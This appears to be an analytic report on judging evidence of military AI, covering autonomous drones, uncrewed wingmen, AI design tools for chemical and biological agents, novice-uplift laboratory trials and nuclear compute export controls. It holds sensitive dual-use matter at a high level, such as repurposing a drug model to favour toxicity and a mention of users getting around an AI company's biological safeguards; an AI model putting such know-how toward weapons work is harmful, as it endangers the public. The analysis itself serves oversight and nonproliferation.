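Russia's Kronshtadt Group has promoted drone swarms since 2021, when it presented a plan for the Grom, a large uncrewed combat aircraft, to manage up to ten small drones. In 2023, it announced that it would develop swarm-control software with another drone maker, which Bondar takes as a sign that Kronshtadt's own efforts had failed. At an arms exhibition in 2024, the company showed only a revised airframe for the Grom. Bondar found no public evidence that such swarms had been deployed, and members of the Ukrainian military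 whom CSIS consulted could not confirm that they had been used. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

Bondar treats the absence of these swarms from the battlefield as strong evidence that they never got past the concept stage, because Russia readily tries out unfinished weapons in combat. This inference is sound for Russia in this war, but it would be much weaker for a country at peace, which may have a working swarm it has had no reason to use.

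### Uncrewed wingmen

A fighter pilot can't fly two aircraft at once, so an uncrewed "loyal wingman" that the pilot directs needs software that turns a general order, such as to search an area ahead, into turns, climbs and use of sensors. Analysts therefore want to know how general the orders are, how many wingmen one pilot can direct, and what the wingmen do when they lose contact.

The U.S. Air Force has published enough about its uncrewed wingmen, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, for an outsider to follow the programme step by step. In June 2026, it awarded contracts to produce the first aircraft and to develop the software that will fly their missions, according to D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*. Ryan (2026), in *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*, reported that it chose six companies for the software. During the summer, two prototypes,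 the YFQ-42 and YFQ-44, flew beside crewed fighters for the first time, but the fighter crews did not control them. In photographs, those flights would have been hard to tell from real teaming.

In early October, the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave one YFQ-44A drone what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives", and the drone's software carried them out in manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). This is evidence that the software can act on general orders in flight, but it comes from one pilot and one drone in a test that the Air Force designed. It doesn't establish how the pair would cope with jamming or an enemy.

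Both prototypes have also fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported on 2 December that the YFQ-42 had launched one from its internal bay in a test. A launch proves that the aircraft can carry and release a weapon, but an outsider can't tell from it whether a person or software decided to fire.

The organisational signs may be more telling than the flights. The Experimental Operations Unit was one of the groups involved in the October test, according to the Taiwanese news report *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A* (曾, 2026). The software specialists and the F-22 programme office also took part. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Air Force now plans a fleet of at least 500 wingmen by 2032, more than it had recently planned. A plan is less of a commitment than a purchase,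 and the next Congress or general may change it. But it is hard to explain consistent plans, contracts and test flights as publicity.

At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed several large uncrewed aircraft that foreign observers took for wingmen. The size and shape of an aircraft on the back of a truck show roughly what its designers have in mind, and its presence in a parade shows that the leadership wants people to see it. The display doesn't show that the aircraft can fly, let alone that a pilot can direct it. Analysts also can't conclude that China is behind, because its armed forces disclose far less about their tests than the American armed forces do. A comparison of the two programmes based on this evidence would mostly reflect how much each country discloses.

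### Software that finds targets and advises commanders

Drones and satellites record far more video than people have time to watch. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known attempt to deal with this, uses software to detect objects of interest in surveillance footage, categorise them and flag them for a person (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, *What, Why and When*, 2024). Ranking software combines each sighting with other information, such as how old the sighting is and which weapons are within range, and gives an officer a list in order of priority. Software that advises commanders may compare whole plans.

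In all these cases a person is officially in the loop. However, people sometimes defer to a machine against their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias, and a heavy workload leaves them little choice. An officer who received 600 proposed targets in a ten-hour shift would have one minute for each, with no breaks. If the officer rejected almost none, the software might be making most of the decisions. To find out how much control people really have, analysts need to know how many proposals each person handles and how many they reject. Armed forces seldom publish either figure, but interviews with former staff sometimes include them.

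The AI model itself is a poor indicator, because almost anyone can get one. Ukraine took publicly available models and trained them further on classified battlefield data, according to Breaking Defense. Russian developers adapt open-weight models, including Meta's Llama and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. Labelled pictures from the current war are scarcer, as are people who can retrain a model when the enemy changes its camouflage. Kronshtadt sells a system called Mushtra-E that retrains image-recognition models on footage from the customer's own drones.

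Ukraine's defence ministry opened an AI centre called A1 in March 2026, and the country is trying to pool as much battlefield data as possible. A new office is a weak sign by itself, but a shared store of data is a stronger one because units have to change how they record and report what they see. Forecasts deserve less weight than either. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI may be taking the lead in combat decisions by 2027. Zelenskyy is well informed, but he is a wartime leader asking other countries for help. A written order that let software approve some strikes would be far better evidence.

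### Human-machine teaming up to 2040

"Human-machine teaming" is a fashionable phrase in military documents, so its appearance there is a very weak sign of weapons development. Rickli and colleagues complain that the British Ministry of Defence's description, the "effective integration" of humans, AI and robotics, would also cover one soldier flying a drone that has image-recognition software. They reserve the term for machines that communicate in both directions, share an understanding of the situation and can take over or hand back tasks as it changes. By this standard, they place Project Maven between a tool and a collaborator, and loyal wingmen closer to a team, though not yet one.

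In an interview, a human-factors expert was sceptical about judging machines by the standards of human teams. Without settling this dispute, analysts can note whether tasks pass between people and machines during a mission, and whether the same number of people are getting more done.

General James Rainey, head of U.S. Army Futures Command, asked which uses of human-machine teaming would be technologically feasible, militarily relevant and ethically acceptable through 2040. Adams and colleagues, five students at the U.S. Army War College, worked on the question from October 2022 to April 2023. They interviewed experts, read published sources and wrote 30 short reports. They also used the nominal group technique, in which people write down their own answers before discussing them and then score them individually. This keeps the most senior or talkative person from deciding the outcome early.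 The final scores are averages of the team's ratings.

The study's main finding is that uses of teaming will spread along four scales:

- from systems that can't converse to ones that can;
- from a human in the loop to a human out of it;
- from AI that does one task to AI that does many;
- from pure software to robots.

In 2023, most military uses were near the start of all four. The students judged it "highly likely", defined as 71–85%, that many important systems would have moved along them by 2040. They expected command and intelligence software to converse with its users and do many tasks, with people mostly on the loop. Supply and maintenance are among the most likely quick successes, and the pressure to act without waiting for a person is greatest in defence against missiles or cyberattacks. The students thought it unlikely (31–45%) that an enforceable international standard for AI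 would exist by 2035.

They had moderate confidence in the overall estimate. The 71–85% range is how likely they thought the outcome was, while "moderate" describes how solid they thought the basis for that range was. They said their confidence wasn't higher because the questions were complex, time was short, and they were not experts in the subject. Averaging the ratings of five non-experts reduces the effect of individual quirks but doesn't add knowledge that all five lacked.

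In one of the study's reports, the students judged it highly likely that humans would stay in the loop of AI systems through 2030, because of concerns about ethics and bias. But Bondar concluded in April 2026 that Russia had probably already used a fully autonomous drone in combat. The forecast may still hold for the United States, and the students expected ethics and law to restrain American forces more than their adversaries. Anyone who applied it to every country, however, would have started looking for such drones several years too late. The study's four scales have held up better than its dates, and analysts can use them to describe any new system.

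*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argues that Britain and America will not have the kind of obvious, lasting lead in AI that they once had in precision weapons. It says they will need new concepts of operations that combine human judgement with machines, and should build on habits that rivals find hard to copy, mainly trusting junior people to adapt and innovate. If this is right, analysts who only count drones and processors are missing much of the capability, and should also read training manuals and watch exercises.

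The war in Ukraine supports the first part of the argument but weakens the second. Private drone schools in Russia update their courses continually, put new models straight into lessons and pass users' complaints to engineers. Bondar considers them one of the most important reasons that Russia has been able to use new drones so quickly, so organisation and training matter a great deal. But Russian volunteers first built the Molniya in garages, and the state paid for mass production only after the drone had proved effective at the front. Russia's government is authoritarian and its army has a reputation for rigidity, yet in this case Russia adapted from the bottom up. An analyst who assumed that only democracies can do this would have dismissed the early signs.

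### What would show that a weapon is autonomous

Sceptics call "autonomous" a marketing word, and the cases of Kronshtadt and the Lancet show why. An analyst can test the label by naming the function it refers to, then looking for evidence that the machine performed that function alone. For the most serious claim, that a weapon chose and attacked a target by itself, an analyst would want four things.

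1. Nobody could have been controlling it at the time. It may have had no radio for receiving commands, or have flown through jamming that no signal could penetrate.
2. It had the means to decide, which requires a sufficiently powerful onboard computer and software that recognises targets. Ukrainian specialists who took apart Kronshtadt's Orion drone did not find the advanced computers that such software usually needs, despite the company's talk of growing autonomy.
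3. It did something that nobody could have fixed before launch, such as following a vehicle that had moved or passing over a decoy. A cruise missile can fly to set coordinates with no operator, so it might pass the first two tests without choosing anything.
4. It did this repeatedly, in conditions that its makers had not arranged. One success may be luck, or the best of twenty videos.

As far as outsiders can tell, North Korea's drone tests meet none of these conditions. In *North Korea preps new kamikaze drones*, Nover (2025) writes that state media published photographs in March 2025 of Kim Jong Un supervising a test of attack drones with AI, and reported that he wanted uncrewed aircraft and AI to be a top priority. The photographs would look the same if pilots had flown every drone by hand. The state media coverage is better evidence of what Kim wants, since he has publicly told his own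 officials where to put their effort. Loose wording can also inflate claims about other countries, as when Nover writes that AI-powered drones handle 80% of strikes in Ukraine, a figure that probably covers drones of every kind.

A Ukrainian case is more specific but still rests on the word of one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He claims that around mid-2024, ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their radio links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them with no human involved in the final decision. The story became public only in June 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine has not confirmed it, and officially forbids the use of AI in the last stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy works in an industry that benefits from such stories, while the government has legal and diplomatic reasons to deny them, so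 neither's word is strong evidence. Evidence may also be scarce because a drone with no link to an operator sends back no video and leaves no record of an operator's commands.

The best-supported case is the V2U, a Russian drone with a range of roughly 40–60 kilometres and a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. Ukrainian engineers who examined intercepted V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them, but found computers able to run recognition software. That meets the first condition and most of the second. In combat, the drones flew where jamming blocked outside signals, appeared to select their own targets, and seemed to coordinate in groups using visual markings. Russia has kept using and modifying them despite civilian casualties. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

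The Decoder, also citing CSIS, reports that full autonomy does not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield. This may not contradict Bondar's conclusion, which concerns a Russian drone and was published in April 2026, because The Decoder's account concerns Ukraine's robots and an operation in 2024. "Likely" is about right for the V2U. The physical evidence is good, but it comes from Russia's enemy, and the third condition depends on what people saw the drones do. Recovering target-recognition software from several of the drones would strengthen the case, as would records of them striking vehicles that arrived after launch.

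## Design tools for chemistry and biology

Engineers can take apart a captured drone to learn what it does without an operator, but analysts who watch for chemical and biological weapons seldom have a physical object to examine. AI's contribution to such a weapon is usually a file describing a proposed molecule or protein that somebody still has to make, and drug companies produce the same kind of file every day.

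A machine-learning design tool is a trained model that proposes or evaluates molecules, proteins, materials or engineering designs. Some tools learn from examples that scientists have measured, then predict a property of a structure, such as whether a molecule will dissolve in water. Others generate new structures that should have the properties a user asks for. Software then ranks the candidates so chemists need to make only the most promising few. Still other tools plan the steps for making a molecule or predict whether a reaction will work.

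These tools are dual-use because of how they rank molecules. A company looking for a medicine wants a molecule that acts on the disease without poisoning the patient, so its software estimates each candidate's toxicity and marks down any that look toxic. In principle, someone who wanted a poison could use the same estimates to find toxic molecules. Developers can't remove the estimates without making the tool worse at finding safe medicines.

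### The 2022 demonstration

The best-known test of this idea began when Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, asked researchers to consider, for a conference, the security concerns that new technologies raise (Hendrix, *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*, 2022). The researchers came from a North Carolina pharmaceutical company, King's College London and Spiez itself. They started with a thought experiment about deliberately optimising for harm and ended with a computational proof (King's College London, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, 2022).

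*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes how researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model to favour toxicity. The model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic, some related to known chemical weapons. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* gives the total as 40,000 in six hours.

The researchers made none of these molecules, so nobody learned how many of the predictions were right, how many of the molecules a chemist could produce, or how many would survive storage. The demonstration strongly suggests that an ordinary commercial model held enough information to search for poisons quickly, but it is very weak evidence that anyone came closer to a weapon. The figure of 40,000 adds little, since the computer could presumably have produced ten times as many in sixty hours.

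Even so, MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition was still using the number in a headline in September 2026. The article's title means "The day AI gives birth to biological weapons", although the molecules were chemicals. The magazine also noted that quite a few scientists think existing safeguards are sufficient.

King's College London called the paper a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to discover drugs. But a month later, the data scientist Chris von Csefalvay called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" in *A different shade of grey* (2022).

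The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, paid increasing attention to AI in the following years. Its scientific advisers held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022, three months after the paper appeared. In 2023 they recommended monitoring AI closely, and in July 2024 the OPCW's Director-General announced a working group on AI. This work began before the paper, though the paper may have added urgency. The advisers had given data analysis and AI their own section in a 2018 report, according to the working group's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

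### Three kinds of tool to watch

Scanners now follow specialised models, general models and automated laboratories. The table shows what each does and who might notice if somebody misused it.

| Kind of tool | What it does | What its provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised model | One family of tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins | Users' requests if it runs online, nothing if users have private copies |
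| General model | Many tasks, from explaining a paper to writing design software | Conversations and code, unless users have private copies |
| Automated laboratory | Physical experiments, with robots following instructions | Customers' accounts, orders, materials and results |

There are too many specialised models to watch them all equally closely. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, concentrates on tools that materially help to design, engineer or optimise something biological, plan experiments, or build further tools. Its paper *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) gives less attention to many tools for classification, interpretation and quality control, which is a sensible way to shorten a watch list. The Forum is especially concerned about cases where an AI agent, a general model that can plan and carry out a long task, operates the specialised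 tools for a user.

General models can now do some of the design work themselves. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models had designed new proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests had found evidence of binding across five targets (OpenAI, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*). Binding means the protein sticks to its target molecule, which is often the first thing a protein medicine has to do.

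In the first experiment described in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins. Specialised models then supplied the sequence of amino acids (building blocks) for each protein and helped choose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%. These figures come from different experiments, so they are only a rough guide to which model is better.

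In the second experiment, the models rewrote parts of working antibodies. Of 182 new sequences for nanobodies, which are very small antibodies, 128 (70%) bound to their targets. Of 272 fragments based on five antibodies used as medicines, 179 (66%) did. The success rates were probably higher because the models started from working antibodies.

OpenAI also compared the models on a computer benchmark for designing proteins around a required feature. Of the designs from its newest internal model, 43.7% met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. If laboratory tests confirm this result, a general model will have outperformed a specialised one at part of the work that model was built to do.

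For scanners, the main change is that people with less experience of specialised software may now be able to attempt such work, because they can direct GPT-6 in ordinary language. An office that tracks only the users of specialised tools would miss these newcomers. But about nine in ten of the new binding proteins failed their first physical test, so the number of designs announced can be much higher than the number that work.

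General models might also be able to rebuild specialised tools that developers have chosen not to release. Britain's AI Security Institute now tests whether coding agents can do this from limited public information, as it explains in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026).

Automated laboratories could matter more than either kind of model, because they do physical work. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry them out at the provider's site. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment from the results of the last one. The OPCW's working group cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations with cloud laboratories. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that an automated laboratory directed by GPT-5 had cut the cost of producing a protein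 by 40% (OpenAI, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*, 2026). Cheaper production helps vaccine researchers at least as much as anyone else, so this result is evidence of a better tool but not of weapons development.

When researchers run experiments remotely, analysts have fewer purchases to notice, but the provider still has to obtain the materials and can record who ordered what. Some of the evidence is therefore in company records instead of customs forms, and a government's access to it depends on the company and the country. The working group found that automated laboratories were still most common in advanced research settings, though commercial versions were spreading.

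### How analysts grade them

Analysts disagree about what to assess. In March 2025, a National Academies committee assessed tasks, estimating how much AI tools added to three harmful uses of biology.

| Task | What AI tools could do in March 2025 | Scale of the possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Design simple molecules such as toxins | Already able to do it | Probably local |
| Make an existing pathogen more harmful | Might predict a few specific features, but data were insufficient | Possibly an epidemic or pandemic |
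| Design a virus from scratch | No tool could do it, and no suitable training data were known | Possibly an epidemic or pandemic |

The tools were therefore most capable where the possible harm was smallest. This was reassuring, but the result in the bottom row held only while there was no suitable tool and no data to train one.

RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading biological tools for their Global Risk Index. They rated 13 red, for high concern, and 15 amber, for case-by-case follow-up, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. At a seminar in January 2026, Zakaria presented the project and described biological design tools as a different kind of threat from language models (*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, 2026).

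The index grades each tool on what it could contribute to misuse, how mature it is and how easily people can get it (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*). Availability matters because a powerful tool that only one company can use is less worrying than a slightly weaker one that anybody can download.

The 13 red tools make up 23% of the total, but the index covers only state-of-the-art tools, so this figure can't be applied to biological AI tools in general. Manlangit and colleagues also point out that the list of assessed tools is not public. There is a good reason for this, since naming the most dangerous tools could help people who want to misuse them, but it means outsiders can't check the grades or notice when a red tool becomes easier to obtain.

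RAND can give a tool a red rating for one worrying function, such as predicting how a virus might mutate. Such a function is far from a complete design, so a red rating is consistent with the National Academies' finding that no tool could design a virus.

This kind of index goes out of date quickly, so RAND is turning it into a continuously updated observatory. RAND plans to search the web automatically for new tools and have a language model sort them before experts review the results. It will publish summaries and share the details only with trusted governments.

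The OPCW's working group, with 15 members from 14 countries, worked throughout 2025. It heard 26 presentations, 13 of them by invited experts, and agreed its findings by consensus. Its report, published in March 2026, makes 16 recommendations. The group didn't grade individual tools, but it recommended that the OPCW keep an up-to-date list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying special attention to tools that the public can use without an identity check.

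The OPCW group also proposed a list of signs of misuse, and suggested four to start with:

- someone acquires or makes toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason;
- a user of a synthesis-planning service makes unusual requests;
- someone uses anonymous access for sensitive requests;
- someone rapidly develops new chemical ingredients or intermediates.

The first sign is probably the strongest, because it involves a physical substance as well as the lack of an innocent explanation. The others could produce many false alarms. Toxicologists and makers of chemical detectors ask about dangerous substances as part of their work, companies hide their requests to protect trade secrets, and drug researchers want AI to speed up development. The group gives no figures for how often harmless users would show these signs, and without them nobody can calculate the signs' diagnostic value.

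### Was design ever the bottleneck?

Many chemists and biologists doubt that better designs bring weapons much closer, because plenty of poisons are already known and the steps after design still have to be carried out. A new list of molecules does not supply the practical experience, ingredients, specialised equipment or supply chains whose absence, according to the OPCW's working group, has historically held back illicit production.

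Suppose a programme needs one year to design an agent and four years to produce it, stabilise it and work out how to deliver it. A tool that made design instantaneous would cut the total from five years to four. If automated laboratories also halved the remaining work, the total would fall to two years, and the laboratories would account for two of the three years saved.

When a design fails in the laboratory, its makers have to start again, so better predictions can save time in testing as well as in design. The National Academies found that AI contributes most to the design stage but may also help scientists learn from their results and improve the next design. They still expected that people would have to test the designs.

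Design does hold weapons developers back in two cases. The first is a state that wants a chemical nobody is looking for. According to the OPCW's working group, thousands of chemicals related to known agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. Such a state may already have chemists, equipment and money, so a novel chemical could be more useful to it than help with production. The working group wants the OPCW to use the same kind of AI tools to find these gaps first.

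The second case is a new pathogen that could spread from person to person, which is difficult to design as well as to produce. Chemists know how to make many poisons, but in March 2025 the National Academies found that no AI tool could design a new virus. They judged that a tool able to do so would bring the most significant increase in risk from AI in biology.

A small group without much training has little reason to invent anything, since something already known would be simpler. The important question is whether AI can help such a group do laboratory work it couldn't otherwise do.

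### Trials with novices

Uplift is how much more a person or group can do with AI than without it. Written tests suggest that uplift could be large. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. On computer-based biology tasks, novices with language models outperformed experts as well as novices with only the internet (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026).

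Laboratory work gave a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled a procedure for producing a virus, and received only the goal of each task and some safety training. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so refusals by those filters can't explain the result.

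Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is no evidence that AI helped, but there were too few successes to show that it made no difference. The results are compatible with anything from a reduction of about three-quarters in the completion rate to an increase of about 2.6 times.

The researchers also looked at the five individual tasks, and people with AI did better at four of them. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though this could still have been due to chance. Combining the tasks in a statistical model, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main analysis,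 which they had specified in advance.

Participants with AI also got further through the work, even when they didn't finish. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. That could matter for someone with more than eight weeks to work. But both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the AI group became less convinced during the trial that AI was helping.

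Many readers took the result as proof that the need for practical skill protects society from novices. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a further explanation in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One step in one task, choosing the right materials from a list, needed no practical skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had also asked for wrong materials and later used them. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt.

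Twelve people completed that task, so the success rate for the practical part was 21% of the 56, or 41% of the 29 who chose correctly. The second figure may be too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, some failures that seemed to show a lack of skill were partly the result of bad advice from AI.

This matters for forecasting because a model's advice is easier to improve than a novice's manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, and they expect that future trials could find greater uplift. The prediction is reasonable, but testing a new model's advice doesn't replace a trial in which novices use it in a laboratory. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that inexperience was never a dependable safeguard,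 since the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills.

There is little other evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a trial, funded by Los Alamos National Laboratory, that used ChatGPT and OpenAI's o1 model. Hong and colleagues place it among earlier laboratory studies that were very small, short or both. Their own trial doesn't cover trained scientists or novices working in teams, and either group might get more out of AI than a student working alone.

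### Telling a better tool from a nearer weapon

A higher score for a new model suggests that the tool has improved. Analysts looking for evidence that someone is closer to having a weapon have to examine what happens after the design stage, and whether an ordinary product would explain that activity.

| What to look at | Consistent with a better tool | Suggests that a weapon may be nearer |
|---|---|---|
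| Test results | Higher scores on computer benchmarks | Toxic designs made and tested physically, with no protective or medical purpose |
| Staff | More programmers and modellers | Production and delivery specialists joining a team that has no product |
| Quantity | Amounts that suit research | Far more of a toxic substance than research, medicine or industry would need |
| Storage and delivery | Tests that suit a medicine or a crop treatment | Work on keeping or spreading something harmful, with no civilian use |
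| Control of the work | A university or company continues to run it | A military or security body takes over after the design stage |

None of the signs on the right is proof. Defence laboratories may legally make small amounts of chemical agents to test masks and detectors, so analysts have to judge the quantity against the stated purpose. A military body may take over work to develop a vaccine. Breaking an AI company's rules is even weaker evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some users had got around its biological safeguards, but it called them "working scientists" and did not claim they meant harm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*.

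The signs are stronger evidence of weapons development when they appear in sequence at one institution. If a team designs a toxic molecule, then makes it in quantity, then studies how it spreads, each step rules out some innocent explanations for the previous one. A drug company might design a toxic molecule by accident, and a defence laboratory might design and make one on a small scale, but few legitimate projects would need all three steps.

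Another sign, not tied to any particular institution, would be a new trial in which far more novices using 2026 models completed the core tasks, for example a third instead of about one in twenty.

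## AI and nuclear weapons

A state that wants its first nuclear weapon needs fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), which software can't supply. AI may matter more to the nine states that already have nuclear weapons, because it could change how they interpret a warning of attack and how safe they think their own missiles are.

Analysts need different evidence to tell whether a state is using AI to build nuclear weapons and whether it is using AI to operate them. Sorting radar data with AI does not help an air force build a bomb, and a state that used AI to build its first bomb might still control it without AI.

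### Where AI could help a state build a bomb

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) argues that AI could make several parts of a nuclear programme easier. Engineers could use simulations to check designs with fewer physical tests. They could also combine design software with 3D printing to make parts they would otherwise have to import, so export-control officials would see fewer orders.

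AI could also help run plants and buy parts. *A Critical Juncture* (Vestergaard, 2025) reports that civilian operators already use AI tools to monitor and adjust gas centrifuges. Counterfeiters could use AI to fake the test data and certificates that come with nuclear components. But Vestergaard found that few industrial uses of automated discovery, in which AI searches for its own solutions to a problem, were ready for nuclear material production.

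Language models may also pass on some of the tacit knowledge that a new programme lacks. Allison and Herzog point out that this doesn't require a specialised nuclear model, because companies train general models in mathematics, coding and science for ordinary customers. They also cite a more optimistic scholar, Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they often have before. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who can use it, just as Ukraine's drone racers became the core of its military drone operations. This analogy is weak because flying a racing drone is much closer to flying a military one than using a language model in an office is to running an enrichment plant.

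Fissile material remains the main barrier because producing it takes large plants or releases detectable traces, whereas a small laboratory may be enough for the final work on the weapon. Inspectors have therefore long concentrated on material. Allison and Herzog list four secret nuclear efforts that have come to light since the start of 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. For the first three, the evidence they mention is enrichment work, a heavy-water facility or a reactor, all steps towards fissile material. If AI raised an enrichment plant's output by 20%, a year's work would take ten months, but inspectors could still find the plant.

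Allison and Herzog also built a mathematical model of the race between concealment and detection. It gives each a score, and a secret programme is more likely to escape notice when concealment has the higher score. They assume states make one secret attempt every twenty years on average, and calculate how many attempts would go undetected over ten years.

| Progress in AI | Ordinary improvements in detection | Large, early investment in detection |
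|---|---|---|
| Levels off | 0.17 | Almost 0 |
| Continues steadily | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Doubles every seven months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

If easier concealment also tempted more states to try, the 0.40 would become 1.44.

The bottom row follows almost directly from the assumptions. Concealment can reach a score of 120, but even the large investment raises detection only to 82, so concealment will overtake detection if AI improves fast enough. Allison and Herzog say that the model is not a forecast, so 0.40 is not an estimate of the real risk. The model's more useful result is that, when concealment is improving quickly, upgrading detection two years earlier helps more than doubling the size of the upgrade.

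### Supercomputers as a nuclear warning sign

In the 1990s, the United States tried to keep powerful computers away from foreign weapons programmes by requiring a licence to export any machine above a certain speed. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) lists the thresholds. Its figures from 1996 onward are for a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

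| Date set or announced | Exporters needed a licence above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. Without these increases, ordinary desktop computers would have become controlled goods. By 2004, most new ones ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the 1992 limit. The arrival of Intel's Itanium chip reportedly prompted the last increase, because a popular server with 32 of these processors would reach 190,000 MTOPS. Buyers could also exceed the limit by linking several permitted machines into a cluster.

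The speed threshold for computer exports therefore depended on the market and gave analysts little information about weapons. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had not determined how particular countries would use these computers for military purposes or what speeds they would need. When the government raised the threshold in 2002, it again justified the decision mainly by how widely available the computers were, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

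Even for nuclear weapons, computer speed was a poor guide to weapons development. American scientists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules. A U.S. Department of Energy study, described in the GAO's 1998 report, found that how much faster computers would help depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on good data from past nuclear tests. China had the most to gain from faster computers, especially if a treaty banned all testing. India and Pakistan could make better use of them after their tests in May 1998. But a state building its first, simple weapons could manage with personal computers. The controls were therefore aimed mainly at improvements to existing arsenals, and would probably have missed a new nuclear state.

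The licensing system created useful records because each application named the buyer and the machine. Cases of evasion were also informative. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe how Russia reportedly got around the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for Sarov, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move the computers to a commercial centre. But each increase in the licensing threshold meant fewer records. The relaxation announced in 1995 cut the number of individual licences for supercomputer exports by almost 90%, according to a U.S. Senate hearing.

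Supporters argued that an imperfect measure was better than none, and that officials could adjust it as technology advanced. In December 2005, the countries that coordinate these controls approved a new measure, weighted teraflops, which counts trillions of operations per second. It suited modern machines better, but any fixed limit would still become outdated.

### What this implies for AI

Some governments now set compute thresholds for AI, usually based on the total number of operations used to train a model. A developer that exceeds the threshold may have to report the model or test it for dangerous abilities. These thresholds improve on MTOPS in one respect, because developers can't get around them by linking many small computers. The operations on all the computers count towards the total.

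AI computing thresholds can become outdated in two ways. As chips get cheaper, more developers cross the threshold, and companies press governments to raise it, as they did with supercomputers. Meanwhile, developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed for a worrying ability halved every year, a developer could reach that ability three years later with an eighth of the original computing. A government worried about that ability would then need to lower the threshold despite pressure from companies to raise it.

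A training threshold also misses anyone who downloads an open-weight model instead of training one.

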